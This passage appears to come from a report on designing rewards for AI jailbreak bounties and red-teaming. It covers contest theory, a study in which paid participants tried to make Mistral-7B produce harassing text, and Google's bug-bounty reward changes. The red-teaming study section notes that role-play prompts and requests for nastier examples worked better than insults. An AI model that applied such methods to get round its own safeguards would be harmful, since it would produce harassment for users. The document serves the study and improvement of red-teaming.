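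The full gain from 75% to 94% occurs only if an attempt costs between $1,000 and about $1,042. Below $750, both people make a second attempt under either scheme. Between $750 and $1,000, one person would still find it worthwhile to continue in the public contest, raising the chance of discovery to 87.5%. Between $1,042 and $1,250, one person would continue in the hidden contest, again giving 87.5%, provided the two could settle which one. Above $1,250, the schemes perform equally.

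### When hidden sharing finds more

Part of this narrowness comes from having only two large rounds. In the full model, contributors can stop at any moment. Let λ be the rate at which effort finds an existing flaw, w the prize and c the cost of effort. In a public winner-takes-all contest, contributors search until their belief that the flaw exists falls to c/(λw), where the expected reward from a little more effort equals its cost. The number of contributors doesn't affect this stopping point, so a larger crowd reaches it sooner but is no more likely to find the flaw.

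With two contributors, hidden equal sharing finds more if and only if

λw/2 > c

In other words, a contributor who knew that their only rival had already succeeded would still consider half the prize worth pursuing. The table applies the model's formulas to two contributors. The cost ratio, c/(λw), is the cost of effort as a share of what that effort would earn if the flaw were certain to exist and nobody shared the prize.

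| Initial chance that the flaw exists | Cost ratio | Found if it exists: public, winner takes all | Found if it exists: hidden, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 89% | 96% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 75% | 84% |
| 50% | 0.4 | 33% | 36% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 63% | 57% |

With an initial chance of 50%, hidden sharing wins whenever the search is worth starting. It loses in the last row because half the prize would no longer cover the cost of effort.

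For a larger group of N people, hidden sharing does better than the public contest if λw/N ≥ c, and it can sometimes do better even when that condition fails. Adding contributors can raise or lower the chance of success. In one case that Halac and colleagues plotted, the flaw has a 95% chance of existing, and the chance of success rises from about 93% with one person to about 95% with three, then declines. Hidden sharing still beats the public contest with up to 13 people, though by very little.

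Between full secrecy and full disclosure, a company can stay silent until a set number of people, n, have succeeded, then announce this and close the contest. The best number is the largest n for which λw/n ≥ c. Suppose a jailbreak is known to exist, each attempt to find it costs $1,020, and an attempt would earn $5,000 on average if the finder kept the whole prize. The company should make the announcement after the fourth success, because four sharers can each expect $1,250 per attempt, but five could expect only $1,000. Halac and colleagues proved that this policy, with equal shares, is the best of all contests in which earlier finders never receive less than later ones. Their proof doesn't cover policies under which the company tells different people different things or makes announcements at random.

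Hiding results is an advantage only when contributors doubt that a flaw exists. If everybody is sure that one exists, they learn nothing from failure about whether to continue, and the public winner-takes-all contest is best. This is probably the case for ordinary jailbreaks of a lightly protected model. The argument for hiding results applies better to a universal jailbreak against new filters, because contributors may reasonably suspect that there isn't one, and a live leaderboard showing no successes would discourage them.

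Other people's failures also have to be informative. If two contributors use unrelated techniques, one person's failure is weak evidence about the other's chances. A failure is also weaker evidence when the person who failed is less skilled. After their own failure, the contributor in the example believes there is a one-in-three chance that the jailbreak exists. Learning that an equally able person has failed reduces this to 20%, but learning that a novice with a 10% chance of success has failed reduces it only to 31%. When contributors know little about one another's skill, the absence of reported successes is weaker evidence, so a company gains less by hiding it.

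The model assumes that everyone has the same ability. Halac and colleagues left privately known differences in ability for future work. They expected the effects to be subtle because more able people sometimes give up sooner, as in their model of contracts. Experimenters have since tested these contests in the laboratory.

A hidden contest also raises practical problems. If the company fixes a jailbreak as soon as it receives the first report, nobody else can succeed, and the others may notice that the system has changed. The company can avoid this by running the contest on a frozen test version, but it must then leave the jailbreak working there until the deadline. Successful contributors might also tell others that they have succeeded. In the model, they have no financial reason to do so when λw/N ≥ c, because the news would encourage rivals who could then take a share of the prize, but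 people who want public credit may do so anyway.

### Techniques that help other contributors

A published technique changes more than beliefs. Suppose Ana and Ben compete for a $10,000 prize in the last round of a contest, and both know that a jailbreak exists. Ana has worked out part of an attack, which gives her a 60% chance of completing it. Ben has a 20% chance. If both succeed, they split the prize.

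If Ana keeps her technique secret, she can expect 0.6 × (0.8 × $10,000 + 0.2 × $5,000) = $5,400. If she publishes it and Ben's chance also rises to 60%, she can expect 0.6 × (0.4 × $10,000 + 0.6 × $5,000) = $4,200. Publishing would cost her $1,200, so under winner-takes-all she has no reason to help Ben, and the company misses an increase from 68% to 84% in the chance that somebody finds the jailbreak.

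How much should a company pay someone for making others more productive? Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2026), in *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, answered this for a team whose members contribute to a single result. The company sees only the result, so it can pay for success but not directly for effort. At the best contract, this product is the same for everybody who receives incentive pay:

productivity × centrality × responsiveness

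Productivity is how much the team's performance improves when one person works a little harder and everyone else's effort stays fixed. Centrality also counts the effect on other people's effort, and on the effort of the people they affect in turn. Responsiveness is how much extra effort a little more money brings. It is lower for someone who values an additional dollar less or for whom extra effort quickly gets harder. If the product of these three were higher for one person than for another, the company could improve the result by moving some pay from the second person to the first.

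Suppose one contributor builds tools. An extra hour of her work adds one unit to the team's performance and also leads an equally productive colleague to work half an hour more, so her centrality is 1.5. If the colleague's work has no such effect on her, his centrality is 1. A company that counted only each person's own findings would treat them as equals and pay the toolmaker too little.

Pay should follow what each person can do alone when one person's work barely affects the others, but it should follow how much each person's work complements the rest when these spillovers are strong. In an example from Dasaratha and colleagues, two of four people are twice as productive alone as the other two, who complement their colleagues twice as much. The first pair should receive about 16 times as much as the second when spillovers are close to zero, roughly the same at intermediate levels, and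 much less when spillovers are strong. In some versions of the example, a company that ignored spillovers could lose most of its potential profit.

To use this rule, a company must know who helps whom, which is even harder to find out than who is skilled. It could count how many later reports build on a published technique, although friends might cite one another to raise the count. Dasaratha and colleagues found that small measurement errors do little damage when spillovers are moderate. But if spillovers are strong and the team consists of groups with few links between them, even a tiny error can lead the company to put its money into the wrong group.

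Collaboration can also reduce a contributor's pay. In their three-person example, strengthening the link between two people increased the company's profit but reduced the pay of one of them, because the company moved incentives to the other. A contributor who expects this may avoid helping, even when helping takes no effort.

### What a finder's rivals should receive

Instead of paying Ana to publish, a company could share the reward between the finder and everyone else who searched. Wu (2024), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, asked which division makes people search for as long as their time is well spent. This aim differs from finding as many flaws as possible because it weighs the contributors' time against what they find.

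In the model, researchers divide their time between a project that may be impossible and ordinary work with a steady income. They all learn from each other's failures. The outcome is efficient only if one researcher's breakthrough leaves the others exactly as well off as ordinary work would have. If it leaves them better off, they give up their own research too early and rely on someone else to succeed. If it leaves them worse off, they continue too long because they fear being beaten. This condition doesn't depend on the size of the winner's reward.

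An equal split breaks the condition because the other contributors gain too much. Winner-takes-all also breaks it when the losers are left with less than their ordinary income. But bounty contributors can usually return to other paid work when a rival wins. In that case the condition holds without a consolation payment, and adding one would encourage people to search less. This agrees with *Contests for Experimentation*, which finds that a public winner-takes-all contest is socially efficient if the prize equals the full value of the discovery.

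When one contributor's discovery helps the others, the others should in effect pay the finder. Wu's example is a group of people fishing in a lake that may be empty. Everyone learns from the first catch that the lake has fish, so each person would rather somebody else made the effort. The solution is a pot that everyone pays into and that goes to the first person to catch a fish. A new jailbreak technique can create the same problem if it lets other contributors earn money from variations. Suppose nine others each make an extra $2,000 this way. The company could reduce each one's rewards by $2,000 and pay the resulting $18,000 to the person who found the technique. It would first have to decide which reports were variations.

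Wu showed that when nobody can say who made the breakthrough, the company can base part of the reward on each person's share of the effort at the moment of success, without knowing how much anyone did earlier. A platform could measure effort by the number of queries each account was sending at that moment. But automated tools make that number easy to inflate, so this approach suits a small group whose members can observe one another's work better than it suits an open bounty.

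These solutions rely on people being equally productive per hour. They still work if some people have more hours than others, as long as any guaranteed payment is proportional to those hours. But if returns to effort differ, people should stop at different points, and a common bonus can be right for only the most able.

For example, suppose a flaw worth $10,000 has an 80% chance of existing. An expert would find it 60% of the time if it exists and a novice 20%, and an attempt costs either of them $1,000. If the expert is already searching, the novice adds only 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 6.4 percentage points to the chance of discovery, worth $640. But the novice can expect $1,120 from a $10,000 prize that is split if both succeed, and so joins in. Reducing the prize to $8,900 would keep the novice out, but the expert would then give up too early in a longer search. Unless the company can tell the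 two apart and set different prizes for them, it has to accept some wasted effort from novices or some lost effort from experts.

### Searching in the same place

Contributors who learn nothing from each other can still waste effort by looking in the same place. Bavly, Heller and Schreiber (2022), in *Social Welfare in Search Games with Asymmetric Information*, modelled people who search for one prize at the same time, each with some private information about where it is. They found that at least one equilibrium gives society the best possible result if two conditions hold. Each searcher must rank the places they consider possible in the same order as society does, and must prefer searching any of those places alone to joining someone in another place or not searching.

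Generous payments for duplicates can break the second condition. Suppose a jailbreak has a two-thirds chance of being in a model's text input and a one-third chance of being in its image input, and two people can each search one input. If the company pays every finder $10,000, searching text is worth $6,667 to each person and searching images is worth $3,333, regardless of what the other person does. Both search text, and they miss the jailbreak a third of the time. If finders split a single $10,000 prize instead, searching text is worth $3,333 to someone who expects the other person to search it too, the same as searching images alone. A small bonus for images is then enough to get one person to search each input, so they are certain to find the jailbreak.

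A bonus is sometimes best placed somewhere other than the place people neglect. In an example from Bavly and colleagues, a prize is in one of four places, with probabilities of 44%, 21%, 20% and 15%. The first player knows whether it is in place 1. The second knows only whether it is in the first two places or the last two. When the second player learns that it is in the first two, they search place 1, duplicating the first player's search there, because sharing place 1 is worth slightly more than searching place 2 alone (half of 44%, against 21%). When the prize is not in place 1, the first player searches place 2, so nobody searches place 4.

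A 5% bonus for place 2 leads the second player to search there. The first player no longer has to cover place 2 and moves to place 4, so the chance of finding the prize rises from 85% to 100%. The bonus costs the company only about 1% of the prize on average. But it works because the company knows the probabilities and what each player knows. A bonus based on bad guesses could move players away from the right place.

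If both conditions already hold, the company can suggest who should search where, and people will have no reason to ignore the suggestion. This would cost much less than a bonus. But the result applies when everyone searches at once. In another example, two players were certain to find the prize when they searched simultaneously. When one went first, that player searched the most likely place, which the other could have covered, and the pair found the prize only 68% of the time. Most bounties resemble the second case because people arrive at different times and compete to report first.

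Separating contributors can also mean that they find fewer flaws, if they might become discouraged. Suppose a developer has two contributors and two systems to test, with a 50% chance of a flaw in each and a cost ratio of 0.2. If each person tests one system, they find an existing flaw 75% of the time. If both test both systems, with hidden results and a shared prize for each system, they find it 84% of the time, because neither is discouraged by the other's failures. Overlapping searches have no such benefit in the model of *Social Welfare in Search Games*, where everybody searches only once. Dividing up the work therefore suits a short test with many possible places to look. Overlapping searches are better for a long test in which people may become discouraged.

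### Paying people to share

A developer could pay Ana a **disclosure bonus** to share her technique. Just over $1,200 would make up for what she loses by publishing. Sharing also raises the expected prize bill by $1,600, because someone is more likely to win. The bonus is therefore worthwhile if the jailbreak is worth more than about $17,500 to the developer.

The bonus may not be enough to make anyone develop a technique, though. Ana can expect to earn $4,000 more than Ben if she keeps hers secret, but only $1,200 more if she publishes it for the $1,200 bonus. If the technique took $2,000 of work, each of them would rather wait for the other to develop it. The bonus therefore has to cover the cost of both developing a technique and revealing it. A bonus for every write-up would also attract trivial ones, so the AI developer has to judge their quality or wait to see whether anybody uses them.

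**Shared credit** would give Ana part of Ben's winnings if he uses her technique. A 30% share is enough to make sharing worthwhile for her. She can then expect $5,460, slightly more than if she kept the technique secret, and Ben can expect $2,940 instead of $1,400. The developer pays nothing beyond the prize, and Ana still expects $2,520 more than Ben, which would cover the $2,000 of work. She earns nothing extra if her technique turns out to be useless.

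However, Ana can now make $1,800 by publishing and letting Ben do the searching. Her own search adds $3,660 to her expected earnings, compared with $4,200 if she had no share in his. A larger share would weaken her motivation further, and Ben's too. Shared credit also encourages people to publish vague ideas early and claim a share of whatever others find later. The developer could prevent this by requiring a technique to be specific enough for a reviewer to reproduce its effect, but that would add to triage work.

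**Delayed publication** does not hurt Ana in the current contest, because Ben learns her technique only after it ends. The delay also gives the developer time to strengthen its safeguards before the technique spreads. The write-ups help people in later contests, some of whom may skip the current one and wait for them. The developer could discourage this by giving early access only to people who took part seriously, but it would need a way to recognise serious work that found nothing.

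The publication date also affects morale. If the developer publishes each successful technique as soon as it arrives, contributors can take every week without a publication as a sign that nobody has succeeded, just as they would in a public contest. Publishing everything after the deadline avoids this, but contributors then can't build on one another's work during the contest. A long programme might publish partial techniques during the search and withhold news of complete successes until the end.

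With **team pay**, Ana and Ben would split any prize equally, regardless of who found the jailbreak. Ana would share her technique without a bonus because sharing raises her expected half from $3,400 to $4,200. But Ben would have less reason to search. Once he has the technique, his search raises the team's chance of success from 60% to 84%, and his half of that gain is worth $1,200. If he competed with Ana using the same technique, he could expect $4,200 from searching. If a search costs him $2,000, he would search as a competitor but not as a teammate. The developer would have to raise the prize to about $16,700 to get him to search in the team.

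Ben is less tempted to leave the work to Ana if they have different skills and neither can succeed alone. Suppose Ana can get past a model's filters but only Ben, a biologist, can tell whether the answers are dangerous, and together they have a 60% chance of success. If Ben does nothing, the team has no chance, so his effort is worth $3,000 to him and he does the work.

Whether an equal split is right also depends on how easily teammates can replace one another. In one of the team models that Dasaratha and colleagues solved, suppose one member's work counts twice as much as another's. If the two can easily do each other's jobs (an elasticity of substitution of 3), the first should receive eight times as much as the second. If they can't (an elasticity of 0.5), the first should receive only about 1.4 times as much. A developer that doesn't know its contributors' skills can't calculate these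 shares, but it could let contributors form their own teams and agree on a split before they start, since they may know more about each other than the developer does.

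## Controlled experiments on how contributors are paid

Models of contests and search assume that contributors estimate their chances correctly and respond to money accordingly. Experimenters can test this assumption by randomly assigning people to pay schemes. This makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in results too large to be chance comes from the scheme rather than from who chose it.

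### A bonus for finding something new

*Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) tests a bonus that shrinks when a finding resembles earlier ones. The bonus is meant to discourage duplicates without revealing anyone's technique. The same researchers had already proposed a market for red teaming in *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*.

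Their 2025 paper is an unfinished draft that gives the number of participants as "over 200" in some places and as 521 and 554 for its two experiments in another. A later version, a chapter of Walter's dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026), confirms the larger figures, a total of 1,075. It also corrects the draft's summary, which says that the bonus raised novelty, and reports no overall gain.

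The researchers ran the first experiment in April 2025 and the second in July, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for studies. Each person had three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small language model with loose safeguards, and tried to make it produce harassing text. An automatic filter from OpenAI scored every answer from 0 (not harassing) to 1 (very harassing), and participants saw the score immediately.

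To measure novelty, the researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The novelty score depended on the distance between a new answer's embedding, e, and the closest earlier one, eⱼ, in the same group:

distance = minimum over j of (1 − cos(e, eⱼ))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. The score ran from 0 for a very similar answer to 1 for an unrelated one. If all earlier answers were about politics, one about sport would score highly. The comparison left out answers from the current chat, so people could refine an attack without lowering their score.

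Everyone received a fixed payment plus a bonus for the best answer in each chat. In the table, B is the bonus rate, h is harassment and n is novelty on the 0-to-1 scale. The last two columns show what two different answers would earn.

| Group | Bonus | h = 0.8, n = 0.3 | h = 0.4, n = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment only, both experiments | B × h | 0.80B | 0.40B |
| Novelty group, April | B × h × n | 0.24B | 0.24B |
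| Novelty group, July | B × h × (1 + n) | 1.04B | 0.64B |

In April, the novelty group could earn at most as much as the other group and usually earned less, which might have made people try less hard. For July, the researchers therefore moved the novelty score to a scale from 1 to 2 (the table assumes they added 1), which guaranteed the novelty group at least as much as the other group for the same harassment. If the novelty group did worse both times, low pay could not be the whole explanation.

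However, the new scale also weakened the incentive to look for novelty. Doubling novelty from 0.3 to 0.6 doubled the bonus in April but raised it by only 23% in July. The second experiment therefore changed both the level of pay and how strongly pay depended on novelty.

### Less harassment and no more novelty

The researchers judged the schemes mainly by novelty-weighted harassment (h × n). They took the highest-scoring answer in each chat and averaged these scores across participants.

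| Average score | April, harassment only | April, novelty bonus | July, harassment only | July, novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Novelty-weighted harassment | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

The novelty bonus lowered harassment by 28% in April and 22% in July. Novelty rose by about 1%, which could easily be due to chance. As a result, novelty-weighted harassment fell by 22% and 18%, although the researchers had expected it to rise.

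The fall in harassment is well supported (p = 0.005 in April and 0.016 in July). For novelty-weighted harassment, the p-values are 0.050 and 0.074. Walter calls both of the latter differences significant, but the July result misses the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among the last 15% of answers, the novelty group was far behind in April (0.041 versus 0.112), but the July gap (0.084 versus 0.106) could be due to chance.

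Another reason for caution is that everyone in a group shared one pool of earlier answers, so one person's early finding could lower the novelty scores of everyone who came later. Each experiment had only one pool per pay scheme. Running many pools per scheme would show how much the result depends on what the first few people happened to find.

### Why harmful answers became rarer

The bonus widened the search only slightly. Participants' messages were on average 0.3% further from their group's centre in April and less than 0.2% further in July. These differences are too consistent to be chance. The model's answers became hardly more varied.

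People in the novelty groups also moved away from obvious attacks. In April, they used hate speech in 37% of chats, compared with 46% in the other group. In July, the figures were 38% and 48%. But the same kinds of attack were less effective in the novelty groups. In April, chats in which people tried to get the model to promote violence had an average harassment score of 0.35 without the novelty bonus and 0.23 with it.

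Walter attributes this to divided attention. Many participants already struggled to get the model to produce harassing text, and the bonus gave them a second score to watch. The novelty score was also a poor guide, because participants could see from it that an answer resembled something already found, but not where nobody had looked. Divided attention fits the results, although the experiments did not measure attention directly.

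Reduced effort may have played a part in April, when the novelty group sent 8.5 messages per chat, compared with 9.3 in the other group. In July the two groups sent almost the same number, but harassment still fell.

Walter suggests rewarding novelty only when an answer is harmful enough. Among answers that scored at least 0.5 for harassment, average novelty was higher with the bonus in both experiments (0.425 versus 0.406 in April and 0.419 versus 0.403 in July). This comparison is weaker than the main one because the bonus may have changed who produced such answers. Still, bounties pay only for valid reports, so a novelty bonus might do less damage in a bounty than in these experiments, which had no minimum standard.

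### Output per unit of bonus money

The draft by Rehse and colleagues uses curves to compare novelty-weighted harassment with bonus spending, but doesn't give the numbers. For the same spending, the novelty group produced more novelty-weighted harassment in April and less in July.

The April gain follows from the payment formula. The novelty bonus was B × h × n, so each B of bonus money bought exactly one unit of novelty-weighted harassment (h × n), regardless of performance. The other group earned bonuses for harassment whether or not it was new. Those bonuses averaged at least 0.222B per chat and produced 0.092 units per chat, or at most 0.41 units per B.

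In July, the novelty group also received the full harassment bonus, plus a supplement for novelty. The averages imply that its chats cost at least 0.266B each and yielded 0.079 units, or at most 0.30 units per B, compared with 0.40 for the other group. The extra pay did not increase harassment or novelty.

The April scheme cost at most a third as much in bonuses per chat, but it produced 22% less novelty-weighted harassment. A developer might find more in total by using the savings to hire more people, although the fixed payment to each extra person would use up some of the money. A smaller bonus for harassment alone might have saved just as much. The experiments didn't test this, so they can't show that paying for novelty was the better way to save money.

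### What lay testers reveal about skill

In both experiments, the top-earning half of participants produced nearly all the novelty-weighted harassment, with or without the novelty bonus. The bonus didn't help either half. Walter concludes that recruiting skilled people matters more than designing incentives for weak ones.

That may be right, but the experiments did not test recruitment. Walter grouped participants by their earnings in the same task, so lucky participants counted as strong ones and some concentration was inevitable. A direct test would measure skill beforehand or compare an open group with a vetted one.

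Participants also chose their methods badly, relying on insults, hate speech and calls for violence. These methods had average harassment scores between about 0.19 and 0.35 in April. Asking the model to play a character averaged 0.52 in the group without the novelty bonus, and asking for more or nastier examples averaged 0.55. Walter recommends teaching people the better methods. But asking for nastier examples makes most sense after the model has already produced something nasty, so its high score partly reflects earlier success.

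An experienced red teamer would probably know these methods already and might find it easier to track two scores. Most participants in these experiments finished in little more than half an hour, and average pay was £6.41 an hour in April and £9.79 in July. The results are therefore a better guide to how untrained newcomers react to a complicated reward than to how specialists would spend several weeks pursuing a $50,000 prize. The target was also weak, and against a well-protected model most newcomers might find nothing, whatever the bonus.

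The effect of pay may also depend on the kind of task. Walter cites Charness and Grieco (2018), who found that money increased creativity in tasks with a specific goal but not in open-ended ones. A challenge to answer ten fixed questions has a more specific goal than an invitation to find any new harm.

Participants also learned their scores immediately, whereas bounty contributors have to wait for a reviewer's judgement. Experimenters can sometimes skip this review. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), the researchers promised people bonuses for the quality of their stories, but paid everyone the same $1 to avoid rating the stories. A bounty programme that did this would soon lose its contributors' trust.

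### Testing hidden results and shared prizes

Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, tested the theory by Halac and colleagues that a company can sometimes do better by hiding results and sharing the prize. They recruited 56 people, mostly students, at a university in Alaska. In each contest, two people had up to two chances to draw a green poker chip from a bag. A green chip stood for a successful discovery and was worth $40, or a share of it. Participants received $6 for each draw they chose to skip.

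There was a 20% chance that the bag held no green chips. Otherwise, the chance of drawing one was 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, depending on the contest. Each participant made decisions under all four combinations of results (public or hidden) and prize rule (winner-takes-all or equal sharing). The experimenters then picked one decision at random to pay out.

The main question was whether people would try again after failing. The table shows the theory's prediction for risk-neutral people, who care only about average earnings. It also shows by how many percentage points the observed rate of second attempts differed from the rate in the hidden contest with equal shares. For the public contests, the table covers cases in which both people had failed.

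| Contest | Predicted at 25% / 50% / 75% | Observed difference at 25% / 50% / 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, equal shares | Stop / continue / continue | Baseline |
| Public, winner takes all | Continue / continue / stop | −4 / −7 / −59 |
| Hidden, winner takes all | Stop / stop / stop | −4 / −14 / −16 |
| Public, equal shares | Continue / continue / stop | +1 / −13 / −48 |

The theory predicts that the public winner-takes-all contest will do better than hidden sharing when an attempt has a 25% chance of success, equally well at 50%, and worse at 75%. In the laboratory, hidden sharing did much better at 75%. At 25% and 50%, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

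The result at 25% is weak evidence against the theory, because few people would notice the difference in value between stopping and making a second attempt. Stopping was worth $6, while a second attempt was worth about $6.06 in the public winner-takes-all contest and $5.86 in the hidden contest with equal shares. At 75%, a second attempt was worth $3.75 and $7.97 respectively, and people's behaviour differed sharply between the two contests, as predicted.

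Sharing the prize publicly encouraged copying, also as predicted. At 75%, people who had failed were 59 percentage points more likely to try again if their rival had succeeded than if the rival had failed.

In the hidden winner-takes-all contest at 75%, a second attempt was worth only about $2.34, because the rival had probably already won if there was anything to find. Surprisingly, many people tried again anyway, so hiding results led to more attempts even without sharing the prize. Deck and Kimbrough left the reason for later research. People may have learned from their own failure but forgotten that the rival might already have won. Someone who made that mistake would value the second attempt at about $9.38 and continue. Experienced contributors might learn to avoid the mistake, and the company would then lose the extra attempts.

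Extra attempts can add few discoveries. If each attempt has a 75% chance of success, two people who each try once will find an existing flaw 94% of the time. If those who fail try again, the figure rises to 99.6%. The large change in behaviour would therefore be worth little to a company unless finding the flaw was very valuable.

Many people also entered contests when they could expect to earn more by staying out. When the chance of success was only 5%, a first attempt was worth about $1.60, yet 66% of people entered rather than take the $6 for not drawing. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to enter, although that result combines contests worth entering with those that were not. If contributors to a real programme behave similarly, low odds alone won't keep out people with little chance of success. However, those contributors would be giving up their own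 time, whereas people in the experiment gave up money they had just been offered.

Everyone had the same chance of drawing a green chip, so the experiment can't show how differences in skill would change the ranking. All participants also encountered the hidden contest with equal shares first. They could revise their answers later, which reduces but does not remove the risk that the order affected the results.

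### One large prize or ten prizes

In *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020) describe a contest with larger stakes and a creative task, which they ran in Mexico with the life sciences company Thermo Fisher Scientific. Participants had 54 hours to design software that would help small clinics and laboratories gain access to expensive medical equipment. The organisers didn't know in advance who would do well. They accepted both students and employees of technology firms, and 184 people signed up, 93 alone and 91 in 39 teams.

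After registration closed, the researchers randomly assigned each team or individual to one of two contests with the same $15,000 fund. One contest gave the whole fund to the best entry. The other paid $6,000, $3,000, $1,500 and $900 to the top four and $600 each to the next six. The fund equaled about 79% of a year's income for a software developer in Mexico.

About a third of participants submitted an entry under each scheme, so the single prize did not noticeably discourage people from finishing. Expert judges, who didn't know which scheme an entry came from, gave the two groups similar overall scores but rated the single-prize entries as significantly more novel. This difference came from the teams, since people working alone did equally well under both schemes. Participants who were more willing to take risks also produced more novel work under the single prize.

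When there is only one prize, a safe entry that comes fifth earns nothing, so contestants have a reason to try something unusual. Offering a single prize may be a simpler way to encourage new kinds of attack than showing people a novelty score. But the judges compared entries with existing products, not with each other, so ten teams could have submitted the same idea and all been rated novel.

The number of entries was also small. If a third of the 132 teams and individuals submitted something, each scheme produced only about 22 entries, so a moderate effect on overall quality or on the number of people who finished could have gone undetected.

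Graff Zivin and Lyons announced the size of the fund before people registered, but not how they would divide it. The groups they compared were therefore similar, but their results concern only how people work once they have joined. An AI developer announces its rewards before people register, so a specialist who would have worked hard for one of ten prizes might never sign up for a contest with only one.

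## What payout records of software bounties show

Unlike the experiments, records of software bounties show who joins, leaves or switches to harder targets when rewards change. But companies don't set rewards at random, so anyone using these records has to estimate what would have happened without the change.

### A steeper reward schedule at Google

In July 2024, Google substantially changed the rewards in its main bounty for the first time since 2013. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and colleagues, all affiliated with Google Research, used the company's internal records to measure the effect.

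The highest reward, for a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on Google's servers, rose from $31,337 to $101,010. The same kind of flaw in the least important products still earned at most $5,000, so the ratio between them rose from about 6 to about 20. A few of the smallest rewards for other flaws also rose, for example from $100 to $200.

Google sorts its products into tiers by how much depends on them, and Tier 0 covers those where a flaw could have global impact. The published reward table lists the tiers, so contributors knew before they started roughly how much they would be paid for finding a flaw in each product.

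Wang and colleagues counted 957 flaws that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024. They merged duplicates and excluded anything that reviewers didn't classify as a security vulnerability, as well as flaws from special grants and live events, which Google often aims at its best contributors. For comparison, they used two other Google programmes, for product abuse and open-source software, where rewards stayed about the same and 199 people found 367 flaws.

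The simplest test compares the average number of flaws per month before and after July 2024. It can't tell the effect of the rewards from a trend that was already under way, so the team also fitted this equation to the monthly counts:

Y = α + β₀T + β₁D + β₂DT + ε

Y is the number of flaws in a month, T is the number of months since July 2024, and D is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. β₁ measures a sudden jump in July 2024, and β₂ measures a change in the trend. The jump reflects the effect of the rewards only if the counts would have continued smoothly through that month without the change. The method may also miss part of the effect, because a difficult flaw can take months to find.

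### More flaws, especially in the top tier

After Google changed its rewards, contributors found 48.3 flaws a month, up 37% from 35.4. Flaws found in the comparison programmes rose 11%, which could easily be chance. But the estimated jump in Google's main programme was 10.1 flaws a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.0 to 28.2. Because that interval includes zero, the new rewards may have had no effect on the total.

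The total is even harder to interpret because Google launched a separate bounty for its Cloud products in October 2024, with rewards similar to the new ones. Wang and colleagues counted the two programmes as one, so publicity for the launch could explain some of the extra reports. When they removed all Cloud flaws, which had made up about 40% of the main programme's findings, the rise in the total disappeared. However, a large grant drew top contributors away from the main programme in December, which may have hidden an increase.

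The evidence is stronger for the most valuable flaws. The numbers of Tier 0 flaws and "high merit" flaws (reviewers' label for reports of exceptional quality) both rose, whether or not Cloud flaws are counted. For Tier 0, the estimated jump was 2.3 flaws a month (p = 0.028). Wang and colleagues consider this their closest result to causal evidence, although it would not meet the stricter cut-off of 0.017 that adjusts for testing three categories of valuable flaws.

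| Flaws counted | Per month, before | Per month, after | Rise in average payment | Elasticity | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about 125% | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |

The Tier 0 rates and the payment rise in the table are estimates calculated from the study's other figures. The categories overlap because one flaw can be in Tier 0, have high severity and earn the merit label.

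The steeper schedule was also expensive. Google's monthly spending, estimated as the number of flaws times the average payment, rose from about $53,000 to $202,000 after the change. Even if the new rewards caused the whole increase in findings, Google paid about $11,500 for each additional flaw, because much of the extra money went to people who would probably have reported something anyway.

### Why the elasticities differ so much

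The Tier 0 figure is high mainly because contributors had found so few of these flaws before. Going from one every three months to ten is a rise of about 900%. If they had previously found two every three months, the same later rate would give an elasticity of about 3.2. The small starting number also makes the confidence interval wide. The direction of the change is fairly clear, but a developer shouldn't expect a 10% higher reward to bring in 72% more serious flaws.

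Contributors can choose to search a Tier 0 product or spend an extra day making a report excellent, but they have less control over how severe a flaw turns out to be. High-severity flaws were also already common, at almost ten a month, which left less room for a large percentage increase.

The elasticity estimate may also be biased because Wang and colleagues measured the change in reward by the average amount Google paid, which depends on the mix of flaws as well as on the offer. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% even though the posted rewards hardly changed. If more high-severity flaws came from Tier 0 products after July 2024, the average payment for high-severity flaws would have risen faster than the offer for any particular flaw, making the elasticity look lower than it was.

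Some of the Tier 0 increase may also come from a change in categories. The old reward table had a column for applications that would let an attacker take over a Google account. The new table replaced it with a column for Tier 0 products and flaws with global impact. If the new category is broader, some flaws now counted as Tier 0 might previously have gone into a lower category.

### Who found the extra flaws

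Veterans, who had submitted a report before the change, found more Tier 0 and high-merit flaws than in earlier periods. Their share of all flaws stayed about the same. Flaws in Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google products, fell from about 29% of the total to 14%. This suggests that veterans moved to harder targets, where success now paid much more.

The number of newcomers did not noticeably rise. As before, most newcomers never found a flaw that Google counted. But a small group found many more flaws, including valuable ones, in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of the most productive newcomers had moved from another Google programme.

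These newcomers may have been more experienced than earlier ones, or the higher rewards may have made them work harder. They may also have switched from other companies' bounties. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, Google's main competitors had not made major changes to their rewards during this period. If those competitors had matched Google's increase, Google might have attracted fewer productive newcomers.

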